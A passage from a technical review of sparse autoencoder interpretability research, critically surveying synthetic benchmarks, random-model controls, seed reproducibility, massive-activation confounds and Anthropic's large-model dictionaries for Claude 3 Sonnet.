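With 5,000 concepts, TopK failed too. It activated about ten latents per input, but only 3% of them were correct. The classical method also failed, with an average cosine of about 0.25. Lack of data may be the reason, since these comparisons used 5,000 training activations and each concept appeared only about ten times. With 100 concepts, the classical method scored about 0.5 when each concept appeared ten times and 0.98 when each appeared a hundred times. However, more data did not fix the autoencoders' failures with 100 concepts, and it made JumpReLU worse.

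These failures all came from training, specifically from the penalty, the amount of data, and the difficulty of learning a dictionary and an encoder together, so they can be explained without assuming a dense code.

### A larger benchmark with too few latents

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test and uses far more data. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Most features belong to trees, in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent, and features with the same parent never appear together. Other features are correlated, and their frequencies range from common to very rare. By the formula above, a search with the true dictionary would need roughly 420 dimensions, so 768 should be enough.

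Of five designs trained on 200 million activations each, a Matryoshka autoencoder did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes trained on the same activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. When L0 was raised, the latents detected more of their features' appearances but also produced more false alarms, and no setting avoided both misses and false alarms.

Ranking the autoencoders by reconstruction was misleading. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit, a design that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, reconstructed them best but had poor latents. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its latents got worse. The more powerful encoder used the overlaps between features to reconstruct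 activations without learning the features. Bricken and colleagues had worried about something similar when they defended the simple encoder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the autoencoders and their training are at fault, because every feature in the benchmark is a direction. This is correct but incomplete, because the dictionaries are also too small. Each has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so it must leave most features out or mix them into other latents. The researchers chose this size deliberately because they expect dictionaries for large language models to be too small as well. For a transformer trained on one narrow task, with only a few dozen features, the dictionary would instead have more latents than features.

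Part of the gap may also come from how the benchmark scores latents. It treats a latent as firing whenever its value is above zero, so a weak response to an overlapping feature counts as a full error. A higher threshold might remove some of these errors without changing the dictionary.

### A July 2026 audit of what latents do

A latent can have the right direction and still never fire when its feature is present. Bal (2026) tested for this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues. The network had 32 features, each active on 5% of inputs, and eight dimensions to store them in. It represented the 22 most important features in superposition and dropped the other ten.

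Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. The results below are for TopK, averaged over three runs.

| Latents allowed per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The autoencoder with 13 active latents reconstructed its input most accurately but learned the worst dictionary. With 128 random directions in eight dimensions, about 11% of features would meet the same threshold by chance, so this autoencoder did no better than an untrained one. Thirteen directions are more than enough to reconstruct any point in eight dimensions, so it could reconstruct its input well without learning the right ones. The wrong dictionary resulted from a badly chosen L0 (the number of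 active latents) rather than a dense code.

These results may be fragile, though. When Bal retrained the 13-latent version with stricter control over the computation, it recovered 18 of the 22 features. Bal attributes this to training settling on different weights, but a change this large makes any single run weak evidence about the setting.

Bal then presented each feature alone, removed its matched latent and measured how much the network's output for that feature fell. In the retrained four-latent version, the typical effect on that feature's output was 134 times the average effect on the other outputs. But two of the 22 matched latents never fired for their features, even though their cosines were above 0.999.

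The toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, as networks in superposition often do. One latent pointed in the direction of one feature in such a pair and fired for it. Because the score ignored the sign, it also counted the latent as a match for the opposite feature, for which the latent could never fire.

Bal treats this as a limitation that better training cannot remove. But the matching rule considers only the closest latent, so it could overlook another that points the right way and matches slightly less exactly. If the autoencoder had not represented two features at all, they alone would have contributed about 0.03 to its error, assuming directions of length one, but the reported error for this setting was about 0.01. It is therefore likely that other latents represented those features and the matching rule selected the wrong ones. Keeping the sign when matching,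 or checking whether the selected latent fires, would catch the mistake.

The claim in Bal's abstract that up to 77% of recovered features have inactive latents also needs correcting. In the experiment, 17 of 22 matched latents never fired, but only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold. In the retrained version of the same autoencoder, three of 18 had passed.

The audit also found a fault in how the subject model was trained. Bal trained toy networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension and nothing was gained by sharing. When each feature was active on only 1% of inputs, 82% of features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none were after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training examples, so at 1,500 steps the network had not finished separating them. Researchers who find superposition in a small model should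 therefore check that the model has finished training.

### Words, positions and children's stories

Tests with invented features don't show how the method performs on features that a network has learned itself. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences so simple that everything a model must represent can be listed. Each followed the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations for the subject, the same 77 for the object and five verbs. That gives 159 possible pairings of a word with a position, and each sentence contains exactly three of them.

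This code is sparse by construction, and the pairings need not be in superposition, because all six models tested have more dimensions than there are pairings. Only two of the models, ModernBERT and EmbeddingGemma, are small, with fewer than one billion parameters each. The others include language models with up to 20 billion.

The score was the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence containing its pairing than on one without it, so guessing would give 50%. TopK autoencoders scored 73% on ModernBERT, 93% on EmbeddingGemma, and between 81% and 98% on the larger models. When the researchers added a training term that tied latents to the known pairings, the scores rose to between 97% and almost 100%. On ModernBERT, the TopK version reconstructed the activations slightly better than the supervised one, even though its latents matched the pairings much less well. An autoencoder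 can therefore represent the pairings well, but ordinary training does not reliably make it do so.

A high score does not show that a latent has learned the position. A latent that responds to "actor" anywhere in the sentence would score over 99% as a detector of "actor as subject", because "actor" is the object in only about one in 77 of the other sentences. Zhang and McCoy argue that the models build each pairing from separate representations of the word and the position. If so, the pairings are combinations too, and which concepts count as correct depends on the level the researcher wants to describe.

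Models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model, come closer to ordinary text. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* first reports a toy test in which the features form a tree, lie along perpendicular directions, and have exactly one latent each. An ordinary autoencoder showed absorption even without superposition or a shortage of latents, so the sparsity penalty caused it. The Matryoshka version avoided absorption.

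The same work then examined a four-layer TinyStories model. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including names. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had separate latents. In an ordinary dictionary with 25,000, the closest latent fired only on variants of "she". A Matryoshka dictionary of that size kept a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.98 with that of the latent in the 300-latent dictionary. However, it reconstructed the model's activations less accurately, often about as well as an ordinary dictionary 0.4 times as wide. This test assumes that the small dictionary had found a real feature, which is plausible for female words but harder to defend for every latent.

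Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used a TinyStories model with 25 million parameters to study unfamiliar input. They trained the model on text without typing errors and then added a typo to every word of its input. The number of different latents active in a passage rose by nearly 30%. They interpret this as the model inferring concepts that are not there. But they had also trained the autoencoder only on clean text, so it may have needed more latents to reconstruct activations unlike those in its training data. Without a list of the model's true features, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

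### Chess and Othello

Board games provide a natural list of features, such as the positions of the pieces, that a network can learn without being told. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two eight-layer transformers with 512-dimensional activations. One learned Othello from 20 million random games, and the other learned chess from 16 million human games. Both were given only lists of moves, never the board, yet linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from their activations. The chess model's moves are legal 99.8% of the time.

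The researchers defined a property for each kind of piece on each square. Chess has 768 of these properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128 (two colours of disc on 64 squares). For chess they added properties that matter for strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then trained more than 500 autoencoders on each model.

Many latents reflected only surface details, such as which move had just appeared in the list. Others detected board properties with precision above 0.95. One fired when the player to move had a knight on f3, and another when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board.

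Two scores measured how much of the board the dictionaries had captured. Coverage is the best F1 that any latent achieves for each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction predicts that a piece is present if any latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for that piece fires, then compares the predicted board with the real one.

Composed latents affect the coverage and board reconstruction scores differently. Suppose a latent fires only when white discs occupy two particular squares. It misses every position with just one of those discs, so it lowers coverage. But both discs are present whenever it fires, so it helps to reconstruct the board. A dictionary made entirely of latents for common arrangements could reconstruct boards well without a latent for any single square.

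Both scores improved when the researchers changed the sparsity penalty during training. Their method, p-annealing, penalises each latent's value raised to a power p, which starts at 1 and falls to 0.2. As p falls, the penalty depends less on how large each value is and gets closer to a count of active latents. The results matched those of gated autoencoders, which take more computation and decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

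This penalty may not suit a dense code, despite the better scores, because it increases the pressure towards composed latents. In the earlier example with two features active at strength 1, a composed latent reduces the ordinary L1 penalty by 29%. With p at 0.2, it reduces the penalty by 46%.

Othello is where this matters most, because its board code is much denser than the codes in the other tests.

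| Test | Known features | Dimensions | Share of features active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts, small version | 100 | 47 | 10% |
| Benchmark with family trees | 16,384 | 768 | 0.2% |
| Toy network in the 2026 audit | 32, of which 22 kept | 8 | 5% |
| Words and positions | 159 | 768 or more | 2% |
| Chess pieces | 768 | 512 | 4% or less |
| Othello discs | 128 | 512 | 3% at the start, up to 50% at the end |

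A chess game begins with 32 pieces and loses some along the way, while an Othello game begins with four discs and gains one with every move. About a quarter of the Othello properties are therefore true halfway through a game. The Othello model also has four dimensions for each property, so it can represent the discs without superposition. If it does, that part of its code belongs in the upper right cell of the earlier table, where the method's assumptions of sparsity and superposition both fail. The failures on invented data and simple sentences occurred with sparse codes, so they need other explanations.

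*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) provides more direct evidence from an Othello model with 128-dimensional activations. Its dictionaries used far more latents at once than dictionaries for language models do. In the late feed-forward layers, the average number of active latents (L0) was close to 128. L0 depends on the sparsity penalty, and the researchers suspected that their training could be improved, so a high L0 alone proves little. But latents also fired more often as games went on and the board filled up. The penalty was the same throughout a game, so the increase must come from the activations.

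The scores also depend on how full the board is. A latent that fired on every position would have an F1 of 0.40 for a property present 25% of the time, but only 0.08 for one present 4% of the time. High coverage is therefore easier to achieve in Othello than in chess, so equal scores would not mean equally good dictionaries.

It is still unknown whether density causes errors in Othello dictionaries, because these studies did not vary density while keeping everything else fixed. Researchers could easily do so by training one set of autoencoders on activations from openings and another on activations from endgames, using the same transformer and the same 128 properties. If density does cause errors, the endgame dictionaries should contain more latents for arrangements of discs and fewer for single squares.

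## Tests against random controls and repeated training

Researchers have no list of a model's true features, but they can compare a dictionary with one that could not have captured anything the subject model learned. They can also retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and check whether the same latents appear. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do badly enough on both tests that a readable label or an accurate reconstruction should count for little by itself. Passing both tests would not prove that a dictionary is right, because separate runs can agree on composed latents.

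### Transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on both trained transformers and transformers with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each. The first was the ordinary trained model. The second and third had random numbers in place of the learned weights, with the same mean and spread as the originals, but the third kept the learned embeddings (the table that turns each token into its first activation). The fourth was the model before its first training step. The fifth was a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding, so the same token produced a different input each time it appeared.

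The autoencoders used TopK with 32 active latents. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether the marks were in the right places. Random and trained transformers had similar scores, both far from those of the noise control. Most measures of how accurately the autoencoders copied their inputs showed the same pattern. Bricken and colleagues had already found high label scores for a one-layer transformer with shuffled weights, and this result extends the problem to much larger models.

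Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. In one, the text is already a sparse code and random layers preserve it. Suppose the input activation is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, most of them zero, and D holds their directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths have not changed, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input, and an autoencoder can look for the new directions WD. The other explanation is that random networks sharpen the sparse structure of their input or even create some. Tests on toy networks gave some support to both explanations, and the researchers left open which one matters more.

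If the text supplies the structure, the latents can still describe the activations correctly. A random transformer's activations carry the identity of each token, so a latent that fires on "Tuesday" is accurate, but it gives no information about what the model learned in training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random transformers when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in deeper layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Autoencoders therefore do capture something the trained model learned that the label scores don't reflect. The spread cannot serve as a quality score, though, because the noise control also had a wide spread.

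### Three features out of 3,200

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues combined a synthetic test with random controls on language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). For the synthetic test, they drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, so the data had the sparsity and superposition that the method assumes. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20.

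When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK matched 3 of them with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also found almost none. All three still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would accept as a reasonable reconstruction. TopK found 99.9% of the features.

In a harder setting, the most common features appeared on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. TopK found 43% of the features and the other designs found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The results look better when features are weighted by how often they appear, though that helps little if an auditor is looking for a rare one. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, the 7% to 9% would account for 50% to 59% of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43% would account for about 99%.

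The data also had only 100 dimensions. By the formula given earlier, picking out 20 active features from 3,200 takes roughly 200 dimensions, with the true directions already known. Even a careful search would therefore probably misestimate the features' strengths. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be learned.

TopK does not do well in every test, and the best design seems to depend on the data, the training recipe and the score. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in 768 dimensions with about 60 active features, which leaves enough room by the same formula. With 3,072 equally common features, TopK's directions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones. With about 9,200 features this fell to 0.23, while the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty still reached 0.78. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on Chanin and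 Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, in which features form family trees. Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it best of five by a different score.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then trained restricted autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. With a "frozen decoder", the writing directions stay fixed at random values, and training determines only when each latent fires. With a "frozen encoder", the reading directions stay fixed at random values, and training determines the thresholds and the writing directions. With a "soft-frozen decoder", each writing direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.

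If the usual tests detect real features, fully trained autoencoders should beat these versions easily. The table gives results for BatchTopK at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. The probe uses the single most relevant latent to detect a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country that Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

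| Autoencoder | Variance explained | One-latent probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The results for labels were similar. Predictions made from them were right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

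Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines "match" full training, because their summary figures take the best baseline on each measure and no single baseline did well on all of them. Full training beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 with the probe and 20 of 30 with editing. Some baselines came close, but most were measurably worse.

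The handicaps also leave a lot of room for learning. A label describes when a latent fires, which depends largely on the reading direction. Only the frozen encoder has random reading directions, and its labels were much worse, with about 30% scoring above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

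This objection does not fully explain the results. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, a direction could reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.31 with a target at right angles to its starting direction. The probe score still fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

The editing test was much less informative elsewhere. Its score averages two results, whether the intended fact changed and whether the others stayed the same, so an edit with no effect scores about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder version explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. A small gap on this test is therefore very weak evidence about the dictionaries.

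Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. A one-latent probe score of 0.72 is weak evidence of a good dictionary if random writing directions give 0.69.

### How blunt the tests are

The tests are part of the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, Chanin audited SAEBench, the collection of tests that most researchers use to compare autoencoders. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random choices. For the one-latent probe, scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The gap between the fully trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder in the table is smaller than that, so one run of the test could not distinguish them, though averaging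 several runs helps.

Two other tests had worse problems. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. They then switch off the latents tied to the bias and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin applied this test to 35 autoencoders trained on synthetic data and to a perfect dictionary built from the known features. The perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of the autoencoders.

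In targeted probe perturbation, researchers switch off the latents for one class, such as one profession, and check whether detectors for other classes still work. When they switched off 50 or more latents, the autoencoders' scores fell as training went on. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

The most reliable measure was a version of the probe test with 113 data sets instead of five, but even it had difficulty detecting small differences. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starts each, and only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence. On several common measures, a different variant scored best from each random start. Published claims that a small design change improves on its predecessor therefore need several training runs, because the result of a single run may be luck.

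### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. They changed only the seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. They then paired the latents of the two autoencoders one to one, and counted a latent as shared if its reading and writing directions both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

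Two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared 30%. The difference cannot be attributed to model size alone, because wider dictionaries also had a smaller share of latents in common on the same model. Longer training increased the overlap, and more active latents reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones.

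A latent that appears in only one run can still be interpretable. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with it. Training a single dictionary will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another seed would have produced. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

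Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. If every feature were equally easy to find and any two runs shared 42% of their latents, only about 1% of one run's latents would be missing from all eight other runs. Some latents must therefore be far easier to find again than others. So a defender of the autoencoders cannot explain the differences between runs simply by saying that the subject model has far more features than the dictionary has latents and that each run finds a different sample of real ones.

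In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often latents reappeared across 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, whose standard version has 124 million parameters. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than the figure for Pythia-160M, but the GPT-2 dictionaries were half as wide and the researchers compared only writing directions.

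The unstable latents also mattered less. They fired less than half as often, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable ones still harmed the copy and GPT-2's predictions much less. Their labels were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose labels more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles. Recurrence is therefore a sensible first filter for someone who already has several dictionaries.

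### What stays the same when the latents change

Rotating two feature directions by 45 degrees within the plane they span, as in the discussion of dense codes, leaves that plane unchanged. If one training run finds the original pair and another finds the rotated pair, both runs have found the same plane, even though none of these latents match. Such a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions, is called a subspace.

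Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one run on GPT-2 lie in much the same subspace as those of another. They reproduced the effect with synthetic features that occupied only a few dimensions. The autoencoders found the right subspace each time but divided it into different latents.

This partly defends the method, because it means that unstable latents are not pure noise. But the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the word "subspace" suggests. The unstable latents effectively spread over 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, and a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would already capture about 60% of another one. A reproducible subspace is also less than sparse autoencoders were supposed to provide. Principal component analysis also finds subspaces, with less computation and no claim to name the concepts inside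 them.

### What more data does

The runs may differ because the autoencoders were trained on too few activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this in October on Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. These are the shares of matching latents on Gemma-2-2B.

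| Activations used | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

More data clearly helps make latents reproducible. At 25 to 50 million activations, reconstruction was already nearly as good as in the 500-million run, but most latents still had no good match. A researcher who stops training once reconstruction levels off will therefore stop too early to get reproducible latents.

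The study does not show whether two runs on 500 million activations would agree with each other. Its figures may also overstate the agreement between runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. Runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

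Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs must converge on the same directions if both minimise the same loss, the data represent the full range of activations, training reaches the best solution, and the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. Extra data cannot guarantee uniqueness, because uniqueness depends on the activations and the loss.

Even a unique best dictionary could be the wrong one, if composed latents give it the lowest loss.

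### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), traced part of the disagreement to an oddity of transformers. On certain tokens, a few entries of the activation reach enormous values, which attract the model's attention to those tokens and can cause a single direction to hold most of the variance. In the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M up to Llama-3.1-70B, that direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The study is a rare seed test that includes a large model.

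This direction distorts the usual measure of accuracy. Call its share of the variance w. If the autoencoder copies it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of all variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Rankings of latents by their effect on predictions also change between training runs. Delisle and Tan switched off each latent in turn, measured how much the model's predictions worsened, and selected the 50 with the largest effects. In five models (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia at 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), 44 to 48 of those 50 did not recur in another run. Among 50 latents picked at random, 19 to 27 would not have recurred.

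A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction at right angles to it. One latent pointing along v can reproduce v with a value of 1. Two tilted latents can do it too:

v = (1/√2) × (v + u)/√2 + (1/√2) × (v − u)/√2

The two u parts cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution as long as it has latents to spare, and u could be almost anything, so each run produces a different set of tilted latents. Switching off one of them leaves the other's u part uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the latent look like an important concept when it is an accident of training.

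An L1 penalty favours the single latent, which has a value of 1, over the tilted latents, whose values total 1.41. When the researchers added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0. The same preference for a smaller total produces composed latents on a dense code, but it helps here.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the copy afterwards. In the models where important latents had recurred less often than average ones, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With an existing dictionary, leaving the few latents that point partly along the dominant direction out of the ranking works about as well.

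The remedy improves the ranking of latents more than it improves the dictionary as a whole. Across all latents, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. The problem also varies by model family. Without any remedy, 87% of the top 50 latents recurred on Gemma-2-2B and 92% on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 38% on Llama-3.1-70B.

These results are compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents matter more. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive link between a latent's importance and its recurrence across whole dictionaries. The link reverses among the top-ranked latents, which are the ones researchers usually examine.

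### The same meaning in different words

A latent that reappears after retraining could still respond inconsistently to different wordings of the same text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded texts without changing their meaning and counted how often an active latent stayed active. They worked mainly with TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. Latents that fired on at least half of inputs nearly always stayed active. Those that fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed active 65% of the time in a dictionary of 3,072 latents with 32 active at a time, and 58% of the time in one of 12,288 latents with 128 active.

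The researchers then varied the width and the number of active latents (k) separately. Width made little difference. When they raised k from 32 to 128, the survival rate of rare latents fell from 65% to 50% on average, even though reconstruction improved. With a larger k, the readings around TopK's cut-off lie closer together. One rare latent ranked 128th, inside the cut-off by 0.022. When the sentence was reworded without changing its meaning, the latent fell to 155th and was no longer active. Of the latents closest to the cut-off, 94% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

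Some of these losses are harmless, since a latent for a particular word should stop activating when that word is gone. The experiment may also exaggerate the crowding. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the autoencoder, which was trained to reconstruct the activations of single tokens. The average mixes the features of every word in the text, so it is denser than anything in the autoencoder's training data.

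They also trained autoencoders to keep a latent ranked above its close competitors when the wording changes. On fresh texts, this training raised the survival of rare latents on GPT-2 from 47% to 56% and left reconstruction almost unchanged. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, survival was already 93% and rose to 95%. The training did not help on Gemma-2-9B. The problem's size evidently varies greatly between models, and GPT-2 looks like a bad case.

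### Training methods that agree more

Much of this instability arguably comes from particular training methods. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty are more repeatable than those trained with TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several GPT-2 runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents most likely to recur. After a little extra training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary.

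*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires each latent's reading direction e and writing direction w to satisfy e · w = 1. If an activation is exactly z times w, the encoder then reads z before any shift. Ordinary training does not constrain this product, and many latents end up with a value near zero, so they write along a direction that they barely read. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the constraint improved agreement between seeds and reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost none in ReLU dictionaries of 4,096 latents. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the gains persist on larger models. They also cite better scores on spurious correlation removal, but these are weak evidence after Chanin's audit.

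Agreement between runs can also come from a shared starting point, so a fair test has to give each run its own. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, an earlier proposal for stability, restrict each writing direction to a blend of real data points. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the stability reported for this method to runs that all began from the same clusters of data.

Choi and colleagues replace the one-pass encoder during training with FISTA, the step-by-step search described earlier. They correct the shrinkage its L1 penalty causes before each update of the dictionary. They also discourage latents that fire together from pointing the same way. The method takes more computation, but it recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings, including those where ordinary designs failed. On two vision and two language models, agreement between runs improved by 17.6%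 for directions and 35.9% for the latents' values, relative to the average of six ordinary designs.

Their synthetic tests also support using repeated training as a check. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. But all the codes in those tests were sparse, with at most about 2% of features active at once. In the dense toy network of Anders and colleagues, separate runs kept returning the same composed latents. Researchers need to measure the correlation on dense codes before they rely on agreement between runs to validate a map of a small, narrowly trained model.

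## What sparse autoencoders have shown in large models

Sparse autoencoders have produced readable latents in some of the largest language models, and changing those latents changes what the models write. There is much less evidence that autoencoders reveal anything simpler methods would miss. Most of the published latents match concepts that researchers were looking for. Autoencoders did poorly in the best-known comparisons with simpler methods, but those comparisons used models with only two to nine billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about large models.

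Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed how many parameters Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 have. Both almost certainly have tens of billions or more, but outsiders cannot relate the results to an exact size.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, using an L1 penalty. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

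| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | How common a concept must be to have an even chance of its own latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | About 1 token in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | About 1 token in 3 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | About 1 token in 12 million |

The last column follows from a pattern the team found among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have a 50% chance of including a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

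Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The team thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take far more computation than training Sonnet had. These gaps are a serious limit for an auditor, who may be looking for something that ordinary text seldom mentions.

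To check their labels, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations of each of four latents. The ratings agreed well with the labels when the latents fired strongly and less well when they fired weakly. But the team had picked these four because they were easy to describe, and had no rigorous way to measure how often a latent failed to fire when its concept was present. When the team compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, the latents were easier to explain on average. Better tools have since made neurons look easier to explain too.

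The most careful check concerned a latent that fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. It also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages but not on a misspelt word in English prose, which counted against labelling it "Python" or "typing errors". It fired on division by zero as well, so the team settled on "errors in code". Forcing the latent to a high value made Sonnet invent an error message for a correct program. Forcing it to a strongly negative value made Sonnet predict the output a faulty program would have given without the fault. Testing a label against alternatives in this way gives much better evidence than listing the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, but the team could do it for only a handful of latents.

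"Scaling Monosemanticity" also examined whether latents are used in multi-step reasoning. Asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet answers "Sacramento". The latents with the largest effects on that answer represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Most of these would have been hard to find by activity alone. The California latent, for example, was only the 97th most active. The paper calls the example somewhat cherry-picked and reports less tidy results on other prompts.

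### What the Golden Gate Bridge latent proves

In the best-known intervention, the team set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times the highest value it had reached on ordinary text, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The latent also fired on photographs of the bridge and on sentences about it in several languages, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.
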